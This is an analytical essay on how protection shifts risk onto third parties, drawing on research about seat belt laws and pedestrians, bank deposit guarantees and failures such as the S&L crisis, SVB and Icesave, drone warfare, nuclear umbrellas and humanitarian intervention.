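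An analysis of all 50 states from 1975 to 1987 found that seat belt laws had reduced deaths in cars by about as much as engineers would expect. It also found weak evidence of more deaths among some groups outside cars. Any such increase seemed small compared with the lives saved, but most of the laws were then only a year or two old, and drivers may still have been adjusting to them.

Cohen and Einav extended the period to 1997 and added survey data on how many people in each state actually wore belts. They used the laws to isolate changes in belt use that were unrelated to how dangerous the roads had become. The method works if the date of a law depended on politics and the legislative calendar, and they argue that it did. Higher belt use clearly reduced deaths inside cars but had no significant effect on deaths outside them. They got the same result when they looked only at pedestrians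 and when they counted reported accidents in 17 states over six years.

One of Cohen and Einav's results doesn't fit the others. When they estimated the percentage effect of the laws directly, without using the survey data, primary laws were associated with about 9 percent more deaths outside cars, a statistically significant increase. They do not think belts caused it. The increase remained when they added belt use to the same analysis, which suggests that something else about these states was responsible, though they admit they can't say what. It also disappeared when they measured the change in deaths per mile instead of the percentage change.

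*Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities* (Anderson, Liang and Sabia, 2022) repeated this work and extended it to 2019, by which time 21 more states had upgraded from a secondary to a primary law. It also used a newer statistical method, which compares each group of states that passed a law with states that never passed that type of law. The standard method can use states that already have a law as a comparison group for states that pass one later, which distorts the result if a law's effect grows over time.

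In the main results, primary seat belt laws reduced deaths inside vehicles by about 5 percent in the year they took effect and by about 9 percent after four years or more. Before the laws, these deaths had followed much the same course in the adopting states as elsewhere. Deaths outside vehicles showed no comparable change. The estimates for the years after a law were all slightly negative and statistically insignificant.

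Adams could find some support in the appendix. When Anderson and colleagues gave more weight to states with more people, upgrading from a secondary to a primary law was associated with a statistically significant rise in deaths outside vehicles in three of four versions of the analysis. In the data up to 1997, the rise was about 14 percent. But the same upgrades reduced deaths inside vehicles by only about 1 percent, which was not statistically significant. If belts caused the rise, they strongly affected how people drove while hardly protecting the people who wore them. That is possible, but an unrelated change in these states seems a more likely cause.

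### What crash reports leave out

Maheshri and Winston argue that police crash reports cannot reveal the full effect of seat belts, however many are collected, because they include only drivers who crashed. The reports do record whether the driver wore a belt, what she hit and how badly everyone was hurt, so they seem a more direct way to learn about belts than studying belt laws.

A driver's chance of dying on the road is her chance of crashing multiplied by her chance of dying in a crash. Suppose a group of unbelted drivers has 1,000 crashes a year, and 10 of them die. They all start wearing belts, which cut the risk of death in a crash by 45 percent. But they also drive faster and now have 1,200 crashes a year, in which 6.6 drivers die on average. A researcher with the police reports would see that deaths per crash had fallen by 45 percent, but total deaths would have fallen by only 34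 percent. The reports would include the 200 extra crashes but wouldn't show that belts had caused them.

This problem is more serious when measuring harm to pedestrians, because any harm a driver's belt does to them comes from additional collisions or from higher speeds in collisions that would have happened anyway. Collision reports don't show how many collisions there would have been if drivers had not worn belts, and they leave out near misses in which a slower driver avoided a collision. Maheshri and Winston add that the pedestrians and drivers in these reports are not typical of pedestrians and drivers in general.

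State totals avoid this problem because they cover everyone who drives, including the great majority who never have a serious crash. If a law leads to more collisions, the total will include the extra deaths. But state totals provide little information about who changed their behavior. Researchers can't tell from them, for instance, whether a rise in pedestrian deaths came from teenagers who felt invulnerable wearing seat belts.

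Maheshri and Winston go further, arguing that crash-based studies greatly exaggerate how well belts work. Such studies, along with crash tests, usually find that belts reduce deaths by 40 to 60 percent, while the state studies find reductions of 10 percent or less. They say this gap shows how badly estimates can go wrong when researchers ignore behavior.

A simpler explanation for much of the gap is that the larger figures measure the effect of wearing a belt, while the smaller ones measure the effect of passing a belt law. On average, 31 percent of people in Cohen and Einav's data wore belts before their state's law, and a primary law added 22 percentage points. If belts cut the risk of death by 45 percent and nobody drove differently, deaths inside cars would have fallen by about 11 percent. Anderson and colleagues found a fall of 5 to 9 percent, which leaves a shortfall to explain, but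 a much smaller one than the gap between 50 percent and 10.

The shortfall could come from riskier driving, which would endanger pedestrians, or from differences in who obeys the law first, which would not. Cohen and Einav note that cautious people are more likely to comply, while those who keep driving without belts tend to be the ones who crash. A law that mostly persuades careful drivers will save fewer lives than the rise in belt use suggests, even if none of them drives faster.

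Automatic emergency braking could protect people outside the car by preventing crashes, but the evidence for it raises similar questions. Maheshri and Winston cite a simulation which estimated that it could reduce pedestrians' risk of death by as much as 85 percent. In a separate study of driver-assistance systems, which manufacturers introduced at different times in otherwise identical cars, they and a colleague found 11 to 14 percent fewer accidents of all types. Because this figure covers all accidents, it doesn't measure how many pedestrians the brakes save. It therefore doesn't prove their claim that the simulation was too optimistic, although they may be right.

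### When the car itself moves the harm

A heavier car can shift harm onto others even if nobody drives differently, as in the head-on collision described at the start. If we assume, for illustration, that the risk of death rises with the square of a car's change in speed, replacing one of the two 1,500-kilogram cars with a 3,000-kilogram one cuts the risk by 56 percent for the people in it and raises it by 78 percent for those in the other car. The total risk rises by 11 percent because the heavier car adds more risk for the people in the other car than it removes for its own occupants.

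The owner of the light car can protect himself by buying a heavy one too. If the two cars then collide, each car's speed changes by as much as it would have when both were light. Both owners have paid for an extra 1,500 kilograms and neither is any safer in that collision, while anyone who still drives a light car now faces two heavy ones. This kind of displacement doesn't correct itself, because each purchase makes sense for the buyer.

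The number of deaths heavier cars cause in a year is harder to estimate. Michael Anderson and Maximilian Auffhammer tried to estimate the cost to others in *Pounds That Kill* (2014), but Maheshri and Winston object that these estimates have the same weakness as other crash-based studies. Crash data can show how much deadlier a heavy car makes a collision, but using them to estimate the full effect of weight requires assuming that weight doesn't affect how often people crash.

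That assumption could be wrong in either direction. Suppose a heavy car makes a collision 30 percent deadlier for the people in the other car. If people who drive heavy cars also crash 10 percent more often, perhaps because they feel safe, the true increase in deaths is 43 percent. If they are cautious parents who crash 10 percent less often, it is 17 percent. The objection therefore makes any particular estimate uncertain, but it doesn't cast doubt on the transfer of risk in a collision, which follows from physics.

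A car's weight makes little difference to a pedestrian it hits. An 80-kilogram person is so much lighter than any car that he quickly takes on nearly all of its speed. Doubling the car's weight from 1,500 to 3,000 kilograms increases his change in speed by less than 3 percent. The car's shape is likely to matter more. A low hood usually strikes an adult in the legs, whereas a high one can hit him in the chest, or a child in the head. Since heavy vehicles often have high hoods, someone comparing light and heavy vehicles may blame weight for injuries caused by hood height. The difference matters for policy because a manufacturer could lower the hood without reducing the protection that weight gives the driver.

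### How much risk belts could have moved

The usual summary of the American studies is that belt laws had no significant effect on people outside cars. That can mean the effect was close to zero, or that the data were too noisy to reveal a larger one. The table converts the published estimates for primary laws into percentages. For deaths outside vehicles, it includes 95 percent confidence intervals, which help to tell these two possibilities apart by showing the range of effects that fit the data. It covers states that adopted a primary law without first having a secondary one.

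| Study and years | What it measures | Deaths inside vehicles | Deaths outside vehicles | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and Einav, 1983–1997 | Percentage change | −6% | +9% | 0% to +18% |
| Anderson and colleagues, 1983–1997 | Percentage change | −5% | +10% | −1% to +23% |
| Anderson and colleagues, 1983–2019 | Percentage change | −7% | +8% | −4% to +21% |
| Same years, newer method | Percentage change | −6% | +7% | −6% to +21% |
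| Anderson and colleagues, 1983–2019 | Deaths per mile | −9% | −4% | −21% to +13% |
| Same years, newer method | Deaths per mile | −7% | −7% | −24% to +10% |

The best estimate is either a rise or a fall, depending on the measure. Percentage changes give a state with few deaths outside vehicles as much influence as a state with many, so a few extra deaths in a small state can have a large effect on the estimate. Places where many people were already dying have more influence when the measure is deaths per mile. Neither choice is clearly wrong, and the intervals for deaths per mile are only approximate because the published figures are heavily rounded.

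If primary laws raised deaths outside vehicles by 8 percent, as in the third row, then applying them to the whole country in the years Cohen and Einav studied would have meant about 400 more deaths a year outside vehicles and about 2,400 fewer inside them. The extra deaths would cancel about 17 percent of the gain. At the top of that row's interval, about 1,060 extra deaths would cancel 44 percent. Even then, the laws would save many more people than they killed, but the harm to pedestrians and cyclists would be very large.

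An increase of 8 percent is hard to believe, however, because a primary law got only about 22 percent of people to start wearing belts. If those people were average drivers, they would have had to become about 37 percent more dangerous to people outside the car. A much smaller response is more plausible. If belted drivers endanger others 13 percent more, the moderate response assumed in the earlier model, a primary law would raise deaths outside vehicles by about 3 percent, and Britain's law would raise them by about 6 percent.

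The British injury figures show little sign of a 6 percent rise among pedestrians, although the new breath tests could have hidden one. A 3 percent rise in the United States is consistent with every row of the table. If every state had a primary seat belt law, a rise of that size would mean about 150 more deaths a year among people who did not benefit from the law. To distinguish it from zero, the interval in the third row would need to be about a quarter as wide. That would take roughly 15 times as much independent data, which would be hard to get from only 50 states.

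## Who pays when protected banks fail

Despite decades of data, researchers still can't say how many pedestrians seat belts harm, if any. Bank losses are easier to trace, because when a bank fails, somebody has to repay its depositors.

Many governments promise, directly or through an insurance fund, to repay depositors if their bank can't. This guarantee also helps the bank's owners. It leaves depositors with little reason to demand higher interest or move their money when they hear that their bank is making reckless loans, so the bank can keep borrowing cheaply however it uses the money. The owners keep the profit if a gamble succeeds, but they can't lose more than they put in, so someone else covers most of the loss if it fails. This gives them an incentive to take more risk, which is known as moral hazard.

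### A bet with insured deposits

Suppose a bank has 5 million dollars of its own capital and 95 million of insured deposits, and makes a bet that will either gain 10 million or lose 20 million. If the bet succeeds, the bank has 110 million, and its owners have 15 million left after it repays depositors. If the bet fails, the bank has 80 million but still owes depositors 95 million. The owners lose their 5 million, and the guarantee fund must pay the remaining 15 million. The table shows each group's gain or loss in millions, ignoring interest and insurance premiums.

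| Group | Bet succeeds | Bet fails | Average at even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owners | +10 | −5 | +2.5 |
| Depositors | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Guarantee fund | 0 | −15 | −7.5 |
| Everyone together | +10 | −20 | −5 |

At even odds, the bet loses 5 million on average, but the owners gain 2.5 million. The owners gain on average whenever the chance of success is above one in three, but the bet makes money overall only when the chance is above two in three. Between those odds, the owners can expect to profit from a bet that loses money on average for everyone combined.

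If the owners had put in more capital, say 20 million, and borrowed the other 80, they would bear the whole loss and would refuse the bet at even odds. But if earlier losses had already wiped out their capital, they would have nothing left to lose, and even a bet with one chance in ten of winning would look attractive.

The guarantee can shift a loss from depositors to the fund without making the bank more reckless. If the bank would have made the same bet without the guarantee, its depositors would have lost the 15 million instead. The guarantee adds to the total loss only if the bank makes a bad bet that worried depositors would have prevented. The fund's bill could be the same in either case, so its size doesn't show whether the guarantee added to the total loss.

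### Taxpayers and the savings and loan crisis

American savings and loan associations, or thrifts, took deposits and lent mostly to home buyers. The Federal Savings and Loan Insurance Corporation insured those deposits, but so many thrifts failed that it became insolvent in 1986. In *The Cost of the Savings and Loan Crisis* (2000), Curry and Shibut worked out who paid for the failures. They wrote it for the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits at American banks.

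At the end of 1986, 441 thrifts were insolvent by their own books. Another 533 had tangible capital of at most 2 percent of their assets, less than half the share held by the bank in the example. Together, the two groups held 47 percent of the industry's assets. Regulators failed to close many of the insolvent thrifts promptly, partly because Congress was slow to provide the money to repay their depositors. Thrifts whose owners had little or nothing left to lose could therefore keep taking insured deposits and lending them out.

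A total of 1,043 thrifts with $519 billion in assets failed between 1986 and 1995. By the end of 1999, these failures had cost an estimated $152.9 billion. Taxpayers paid $123.8 billion of this (81 percent), or roughly $500 for every American in 1990. The thrift industry paid the other $29.1 billion through insurance premiums and other contributions. It covered 35 percent of the cost of the earlier failures, which its own insurer had handled, but only 9 percent of the cost of the later ones.

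Some published estimates of the cost were as high as $500 billion, partly because some analysts added decades of interest on the money the government had borrowed. Curry and Shibut object that someone who buys a $100,000 house with a 30-year loan at 10 percent pays more than $300,000 in all, but the house still costs $100,000. They are right about the size of the loss, but borrowing shifts part of it onto people who were children when the thrifts failed.

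Their total also leaves out lawsuits by firms that had taken over failing thrifts and later accused the government of breaking its promises about how they could count their capital. By July 2000, judgments and settlements came to about $1.2 billion. A single award of $909 million made up most of this, but an appeals court set it aside the following year, according to Citron's *The Continuing Cost of the S&L Crisis* (2001).

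Moral hazard accounts for only part of the $124 billion that taxpayers paid to honor the guarantee. Curry and Shibut also list volatile interest rates, regional slumps, looser rules, too few examiners and a change in the tax treatment of commercial property. A cautious thrift with long-term home loans at low fixed rates could have failed when it had to pay depositors much higher rates. Nobody can calculate from the total alone how much of the loss was due to gambling.

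### Other banks and the bill for 2023

Silicon Valley Bank had about $209 billion in assets and had invested heavily in long-term government bonds and mortgage securities. When interest rates rose, these investments lost at least $4.52 billion in value, and in March 2023 depositors rushed to withdraw their money (Stempel, 2026, *FDIC defeats $1.71 billion claim over Silicon Valley Bank collapse*). Most of the deposits were uninsured, because the FDIC covers only $250,000 per depositor at each bank.

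On March 12, the government used an emergency power to protect all depositors at Silicon Valley Bank and at Signature Bank, which had also failed. By law, the FDIC had to charge the banking industry for the cost of protecting the uninsured depositors. It did this through a special assessment, which banks paid on top of their regular insurance premiums.

When the FDIC adopted the charge in November 2023, it expected to collect $16.3 billion from 114 banking organizations. The law firm Venable (2023) lists 66 of them with assets between $5 billion and $50 billion and 48 with more. Organizations with less than $5 billion in assets paid nothing, which exempted most of the country's more than 4,000 insured banks. The charge was based on each organization's uninsured deposits above $5 billion at the end of 2022. In an FDIC example, an organization with $7.5 billion in uninsured deposits would owe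 $840,000 a quarter. Because the end of 2022 had already passed, banks couldn't reduce their bills by changing their deposits, and the charge couldn't have made them more careful before the failures unless they had expected it.

The amount changed as the FDIC sold the failed banks' assets. By March 2024 it had risen to $19.2 billion, out of a total loss of $22.5 billion, and the FDIC planned to collect for ten quarters instead of eight. By September 2025 it had fallen to $16.7 billion, partly because some of the assets the FDIC had kept were doing better than expected. The FDIC therefore cut the eighth and last payment by $246 million, to $1.9 billion (FDIC, *Special Assessment Collection*, 2025). The American Bankers Association asked the FDIC to postpone or halve that payment (ABA Banking Journal, *ABA urges FDIC to pause special assessment collection*, 2026).

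The bankers' main argument concerned a lawsuit in which Silicon Valley Bank's former parent company claimed $1.71 billion from the FDIC. The FDIC had already counted that sum as a loss when it billed the banks. In August 2026, a federal judge rejected the claim and found that the bank's executives, encouraged by the board, had negligently taken excessive risks. If the ruling becomes final and other losses don't rise, the banks will have paid up to $1.71 billion too much, about a tenth of the bill. The FDIC has promised to deduct any excess from their future premiums.

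It is debatable whether the banks that paid were third parties. They hadn't chosen Silicon Valley Bank's bonds, and they paid at the same rate regardless of how carefully they had managed their own investments. But the FDIC (2023) argued that banks with large uninsured deposits were the most exposed to runs and had gained most from the rescue. On that view, they were paying after the fact for protection they had received.

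The case is also weak evidence that guarantees make banks reckless. At the trial, the FDIC said the executives had "gambled" with depositors' funds, while the former parent company called this hindsight (Sanneh, 2026, *SVB, FDIC begin trial over $1.7 billion in deposits*). Even if the executives did gamble, most of the money came from depositors with no formal guarantee, who had good reason to watch the bank but mostly didn't until it was too late. Some of them may have expected a rescue, and such depositors have more reason to expect one next time.

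### British and Dutch payments for an Icelandic bank

Landsbanki, an Icelandic bank, collected savings in Britain and the Netherlands through online accounts called Icesave. Because it operated there through its own branches, the savers depended on Iceland's guarantee fund for the European minimum of €20,000 each. When Iceland's largest banks all collapsed in the autumn of 2008, the fund couldn't pay. The British and Dutch governments repaid the savers and asked Iceland for the money. Iceland's government agreed to terms, but voters rejected them in two referendums. *The outer reach of state obligations under deposit guarantee schemes* (Petursson and Sigurbjörnsdottir, 2013) reports that Britain had also used its anti-terrorism law to freeze Landsbanki's assets.

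The EFTA Surveillance Authority, which enforces European market rules in Iceland, took the country to court with the European Commission's support. It argued that Iceland had broken the rules on deposit guarantees by leaving the Icesave savers unpaid, and had discriminated against them by looking after domestic savers first. The EFTA Court dismissed the whole case in January 2013 (*Application of the EFTA Surveillance Authority in the case of Icesave dismissed*, 2013). European law required Iceland to set up and supervise a guarantee scheme, but the court held that the state did not have to pay the scheme's debts after what the court called an "enormous event".

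Sanchez-Graells complains in *A bunch of perfectly useless deposit-guarantee schemes will do* that the ruling makes deposit guarantees much less effective. He has a point, since savers most need a guarantee when a whole banking system fails. But making Iceland pay would have moved the loss to Icelandic taxpayers, most of whom had no more say in Landsbanki's lending than the Dutch did. In February 2014, British and Dutch authorities were still claiming up to €3.5 billion from the guarantee fund, according to a later note on EurActiv (2013). That was about €11,000 for each person in Iceland.

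The two governments took over the savers' claims on what remained of Landsbanki, and its estate had largely repaid those claims by early 2016. For more than seven years, the governments bore the risk that it wouldn't. The EU rewrote its rules on deposit guarantees in 2014, and Brussels Report notes that if Iceland joined the EU, the EU's own court would not have to follow the Icesave ruling.

### Why losses cross borders

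Icesave is a single case from an extraordinary year, but two studies looked at many banks for signs that risk moves abroad. In *When the cat's away the mice will play* (2013), Ongena, Popov and Udell studied lending by 155 banks to 9,613 firms in 16 European countries to see whether banks that face strict rules at home take more risk in other countries. They compared each bank's lending standards with the regulations in its home country. Lending standards abroad were lower among banks whose home countries restricted their activities more tightly and, to a lesser degree, among banks with higher capital requirements at home. Both effects were stronger where home supervisors were less efficient.

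Popov (2012), in *Does regulation at home affect bank risk-taking abroad?*, suggests that strict rules that curb bank risk in one market may push it into another. The study shows only an association, though, and banks from strictly regulated countries may differ in other ways, such as which foreign markets they choose. Looser lending abroad also helps some firms that would otherwise have had no loans.

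The results on activity restrictions and capital are safer to rely on than the one on barriers to new banks. The published abstract links *lower* barriers at home with weaker lending standards abroad, but Ongena and colleagues wrote "higher" in a 2011 draft. The change may only correct a slip, but it reverses the meaning.

Supervisors can also let losses move abroad by waiting too long to act. Suppose a supervisor could stop the bank in the earlier example from making its bet at even odds. If everyone affected lives in her country, she should stop it, because the country would lose 5 million on average. But if foreigners bear 80 percent of the 15 million shortfall, the bet costs other people in her country only 1.5 million on average, which is less than the owners' average gain of 2.5 million. A supervisor who counts only domestic gains and losses will then allow the bet, even though it still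 loses 5 million on average across both countries.

Foreign shareholders have the opposite effect. If foreigners also own 80 percent of the bank, the country gets only 0.5 million of the average gain and still bears 1.5 million of the loss, so the supervisor again has a reason to step in. Beck, Todorov and Wagner set out this logic in a formal model in *Supervising cross-border banks* (2013). They concluded that foreign deposits, foreign assets and foreign ownership each distort a supervisor's incentives, but that the distortions can cancel out if a bank has a balanced amount of each.

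They then tested the model on banks in which supervisors had intervened during the financial crisis. Banks with more foreign deposits and assets, and fewer foreign shareholders, were in worse condition by the time supervisors acted. One would expect this if supervisors worry less about losses abroad. But international banks are also harder to understand and to close, which could cause delays even if the supervisor cared equally about everyone. That explains the shareholder result less well, because foreign owners presumably don't make a bank any simpler.

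Silva reports that cooperation between supervisors made smaller cross-border banking groups safer, but not larger ones. This may be because, when two countries begin to cooperate, a very large bank can move its risks to a part of its group in a third country.

### Runs that a guarantee prevents

Third parties can also gain from a guarantee, because it prevents bank runs. Suppose the bank in the example makes no bet. Its loans are worth 100 million if it can wait for borrowers to repay them, but only 85 million if it has to sell them this week. Its depositors' 95 million is safe unless they all want it at once, in which case the bank has to sell and the last people in line lose 10 million between them. Each depositor therefore has a reason to run as soon as she thinks others will, so a sound bank can fail. Its borrowers then lose their source of credit, businesses may be unable to pay their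 staff, and depositors at similar banks start to worry. A guarantee that people believe in removes the reason to run, so the guarantor may never have to pay.

The net effect on outsiders depends on how likely a run is and how much damage it would do. In the example, a guarantee that leads the bank to take the bet costs the fund 7.5 million on average. If a run would cost outsiders 100 million and the guarantee removes a 10 percent chance of one, it saves them 10 million on average and leaves them 2.5 million better off. If it removes only a 5 percent chance, they are 2.5 million worse off.

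The 2023 rescue may well have been worth its cost, even to the banks that paid for it. First Republic, another large bank, failed the same year despite the rescue, and a wider panic could easily have cost the industry more than $16.7 billion. But the FDIC was justifying a charge when it said these banks had benefited most, and nobody could observe the runs that the rescue may have prevented.

Insured depositors had no reason to leave an insolvent thrift, so the guarantee that prevented panics also helped bad thrifts survive. Taxpayers would probably have lost much less if regulators had closed the insolvent thrifts in 1986. A guarantee is therefore much more likely to benefit outsiders when supervisors close failing banks quickly. Worryingly, supervisors seem to be slower when foreigners bear the loss.

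### Sending the bill afterwards

No one can identify the pedestrians who would have lived if drivers had not worn seat belts, or charge the drivers for those deaths. In finance, the people who pay are often known, and a government can decide afterwards who they should be. The FDIC knew which organizations owed money for the 2023 bank failures, and could charge them more or refund some of it as its estimate of the losses changed. The law had shifted the burden of protecting uninsured depositors from taxpayers to large banks before anyone knew how much that would cost.

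It is much harder to make whoever took the risk pay for the losses. Silicon Valley Bank no longer existed, so its competitors paid. The FDIC is suing 17 of the bank's former executives and directors for billions of dollars, but few people have that much. The thrifts' losses were too large for their industry to absorb, and Britain and the Netherlands couldn't make Iceland pay.

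## When protected states put foreign populations at risk

Britain and the Netherlands could ask Iceland for their money back, but people who die in another country's war or weapons test can't be repaid. Foreigners also can't vote against the government that endangers them. A government that keeps its own citizens safe may therefore accept more danger for foreigners than it would if both groups shared the risk. The evidence on whether governments do this comes from air wars, alliances, rebellions and nuclear tests.

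### Bombing from a safe height

In *The New Western Way of War* (2005), the sociologist Martin Shaw argues that Western governments try to fight without losing many of their own soldiers, because those deaths reduce support for leaders at home. They do this partly by shifting danger onto others, including civilians in the country they are attacking. Shaw calls this *risk-transfer war*, and in *The Kosovo War Ten Years After* (2009) he presents NATO's 1999 air campaign as a pioneering example.

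From March to June 1999, NATO bombed Yugoslavia to stop its forces from killing and expelling Kosovo's Albanians. For much of the campaign, NATO's pilots stayed above 15,000 feet, where Serbian air defenses had little chance of hitting them, and none of them died in combat. Human Rights Watch later estimated that the bombs killed about 500 civilians.

At that height, pilots have more trouble telling a military vehicle from a civilian one. On April 14, NATO aircraft attacked vehicles near Djakovica that turned out to be carrying refugees, and killed about 70 of the people NATO had gone to war to protect. Flying lower would have made such mistakes less likely but put the pilots in more danger. Ground troops might also have helped, because Serbian units would have had to gather to fight them and would then have been easier to bomb without hitting civilians. According to *Casual War* (2000),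 precision weapons let NATO fight from the air alone and avoid the political risk of sending troops.

Flying high matters much less when the target is a bridge, since a guided bomb doesn't depend on the pilot's eyesight. In 2000, a committee advising the prosecutor of the Yugoslav war crimes tribunal accepted that pilots at 15,000 feet might not have been able to check a target by eye. But it thought modern technology had nearly always allowed NATO to tell military targets from civilian ones.

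Precision weapons also kill far fewer civilians than the bombing of whole cities did in earlier wars. Shaw's essay *Risk-Transfer Militarism and the Legitimacy of War After Iraq* concedes that risk-transfer war comes closer to meeting the criteria for a just war than "degenerate war," in which armies systematically attack civilians. He still describes risk-transfer war as a "militarism of small massacres."

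Flying high protected the pilots and probably made attacks on vehicles more dangerous for civilians. If NATO would otherwise have attacked the same vehicles from lower down, this meets the test for displacement, because the civilians were worse off than they would have been without the pilots' protection. Displacement is much harder to establish for the war as a whole. If the alternative was a ground invasion, more civilians might have died. If NATO would not have fought at all, its bombs would have killed nobody, but Serbian forces would have been less constrained in Kosovo.

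### Drones and the decision to attack

A drone keeps the attacker's pilot out of danger, much as a seat belt protects a driver. If it is also more accurate, it spares bystanders too, as better brakes do. If a drone strike kills half as many civilians as the attack it replaces, foreign civilians are better off as long as drones lead the government to attack less than twice as often.

In *The Ethics of Drone Strikes* (2015) and a later book, *Drones and Support for the Use of Force*, Walsh and Schulzke examined whether lowering the risks of conflict for a state encourages war. Their survey experiments found that Americans were more supportive of attacks by drones than of attacks by ground troops.

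However, this difference may reflect more than concern for soldiers, because people may draw conclusions about a conflict from the weapons a government chooses. When researchers later repeated the experiments but told participants that the weather had determined whether the attack would use drones or troops, support was about the same for both. In surveys in Italy, Poland and Germany, people also preferred drone strikes, but telling them that drones reduce the danger to soldiers made no significant difference.

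Lin-Greenberg (2019), in *Remote Controlled Restraint*, surveyed military officers as well as the public. He asked 78 officers whether they would recommend an attack on a hostile state's chemical weapons plant. The scenario had three versions, in which the United States would send ground troops, a crewed bomber or drones. In all three, the enemy had a 50 percent chance of attacking the American forces, and the mission had a moderate chance of success.

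He also asked 303 members of the public whether the United States should launch the attack. Another 1,609 people rated the plan after reading that it was either likely or unlikely to succeed.

| Forces used | Officers who would launch | Public who would launch | Public approval, success unlikely | Public approval, success likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ground troops | 8% | 61% | 16% | 53% |
| Crewed bomber | 31% | 52% | 20% | 61% |
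| Drones | 63% | 57% | 40% | 77% |

Officers were about eight times as likely to launch the attack with drones as with ground troops. Each group had only 25 to 27 officers, but a gap this large is unlikely to be due to chance. Among the 303 members of the public, the type of force made no significant difference. It did matter in the larger sample, but the chance of success mattered more. People preferred ground troops who would probably succeed to drones that would probably fail.

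Nothing in the scenario suggested that drones would be safer for people living near the plant, so the officers seem to have been responding mainly to the danger to their own side. A third of those in the drone group gave the low risk to American forces as their reason. But officers also considered what might happen afterwards, and one lieutenant colonel worried that a failed attack could trigger the use of the chemical weapons it was supposed to prevent.

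#### What happens when someone shoots back

Lin-Greenberg also ran wargames at MIT Lincoln Labs and Harvard in fall 2017, described in *Game of Drones* (2019). He divided 28 people with military experience into seven teams and presented them with a crisis between two invented states: Dakastan, an American ally, and Katunia, its hostile neighbor.

In one game, seven teams had to photograph a suspected terrorist training camp just inside Katunia. Six sent only a drone, and the seventh sent a drone and a crewed plane. All seven discussed the risk of American casualties. Because they had to send an aircraft, the game shows which type they preferred but not whether they would have called off the mission without a drone.

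In another game, described in *Wargame of Drones* (Lin-Greenberg 2022), Katunia shot down an American reconnaissance aircraft. Four teams learned that it was an uncrewed drone, and three that it was a plane whose crew of four had died. None of the drone teams recommended military strikes, while all three of the others did.

Seven teams is a tiny sample, but the result is stronger evidence than that number suggests. If three of the teams would have ordered strikes no matter what Katunia had shot down, random assignment had only a 1-in-35 chance of putting all three in the crewed-plane group. Officers in a survey of 158 also favored a stronger response to losing a crewed aircraft than to losing a drone, even when the pilot survived.

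A state's restraint after losing a drone can protect third parties. In October 2015, Turkey shot down a Russian drone, and Russia publicly ignored it. A month later, Turkey shot down a Russian jet, and Russia, angry with Turkey, bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria. However, another of Lin-Greenberg's wargames suggests that states are more willing to shoot down drones than crewed aircraft because they expect little retaliation.

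Lin-Greenberg's book, *The Remote Revolution*, combines these findings. According to MIT News' *How drones are altering contemporary warfare* (2025), he thinks that drones lead states to use force in more situations, but that the resulting confrontations don't necessarily escalate. He calls the extra willingness to use force a moral hazard, though it is closer to risk compensation, since nobody else has promised to bear the loss.

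The officers' answers suggest that drones make attacks more likely, at least in hypothetical scenarios. But the experiments did not measure harm to foreign civilians, who could suffer from more frequent attacks and benefit from milder retaliation. People may also take more risks in a game than they would in a real crisis. It is therefore plausible but unproven that drones shift risk onto foreign civilians.

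### Allies under a nuclear guarantee

A state may also take more risks because a stronger country has promised to defend it. Under a "nuclear umbrella," a patron with nuclear weapons promises to protect a client state that has none. The client may then pick fights with its neighbors, expecting its patron to help if war breaks out.

Narang and Mehta (2019), in *The Unforeseen Consequences of Extended Deterrence*, looked for this effect in data on how states behaved in crises from 1950 to 2000. They found no evidence that a nuclear guarantee made war more likely or even increased lower-level violence between the two sides. Instead, other states seemed to offer protected states more concessions to avoid a damaging fight.

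A guarantee can harm a rival without causing a war. Suppose a state and its rival dispute land worth 100 to each of them, and a war would do each of them 10 worth of damage. If the rival has a 50 percent chance of winning, a war is worth 40 to it on average, so it will accept any deal that leaves it at least 40. A guarantee that cuts its chance of winning to 20 percent lowers that minimum to 10. The protected state can now demand up to 90 instead of 60, and the rival will still accept.

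Nuclear powers might also choose to protect cautious states. Benson, Meirowitz and Ramsay describe arguments that leaders may avoid allies likely to behave recklessly, or write treaties that restrain them. If so, clients might start no more wars than other states, even if a guarantee made every client somewhat bolder. But Benson and colleagues also point out that an ally's aggressiveness can strengthen deterrence, which gives states a reason to want such allies.

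Mehta (2023), in *The Patron's Dilemma*, argues that the mechanisms that make nuclear umbrellas work also increase the risk of moral hazard. A patron can reduce that risk by leaving the client unsure of its support, but this could encourage the client's enemies to attack.

On this evidence, nuclear guarantees don't shift violence onto other countries, though they may shift other losses onto them if we count the concessions as harm. A rival that gives up land is worse off, and the people living there, who had no say in the guarantee, may be too. But if the guarantee also prevents an attack on the protected state, many people on both sides may be better off.

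### Rebels who expect a rescue

Governments have increasingly accepted a responsibility to protect civilians from genocide and ethnic cleansing, by force if necessary. Kuperman argues in *The Moral Hazard of Humanitarian Intervention* (2008) that this commitment can cause some of the killing it is meant to prevent.

Few persecuted groups take up arms. In 1995 data cited by Kuperman, only 22 of 268 disadvantaged groups were fighting at least a medium-sized guerrilla war. Rebellion is dangerous because the state may retaliate against the whole group, including people who wanted nothing to do with it. If the rebels expect foreign help, however, rebellion seems less dangerous and more likely to succeed. Kuperman thinks such help sometimes brings the rebels victory but usually comes too late, or is too weak, to save the civilians.

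He says that some rebels are merely reckless, but that others commit a kind of fraud by attacking officials to provoke a massacre that will bring in foreign forces. He argues that the hope of intervention helps to explain rebellions in Bosnia and Kosovo. Shaw similarly says in *The Kosovo War Between Two Eras* that the Kosovo Liberation Army, the main Albanian rebel group, tried to provoke a crisis that would force the West to intervene. NATO was aware of the danger and said in 1998 that it did not want to become the rebels' air force, but it bombed their enemy the following year.

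Kuperman has to explain why the prospect of intervention would encourage rebels without deterring the state from killing civilians. He suggests that both sides may believe what they want to believe, or that the state may want to frighten other groups out of rebelling. These explanations are possible, but they make the theory harder to test because they let the same expectation of intervention have opposite effects on the two sides.

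Critics have also questioned whether rebellion explains as much of the killing as Kuperman believes. He cites a study in which the victims' group had challenged the state's authority in 30 of 44 episodes of mass killing between 1943 and 1988, but notes that Jon Western disputes this interpretation. *Gambling on Humanitarian Intervention* (Crawford and Kuperman, 2006) includes several skeptics who offer other explanations for the violence.

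In *Some Caution, Please*, Bílková warns against applying an idea from insurance to humanitarian intervention too hastily, and argues that the analysis should include the probability of genocidal violence. That probability matters because some groups are in great danger whether or not they rebel. Suppose a group has a 40 percent chance of suffering a massacre if it stays quiet and a 50 percent chance if it rebels. If the hope of rescue leads it to rebel, that hope has raised the risk by 10 percentage points, even if people blame the rebellion for any massacre that follows.

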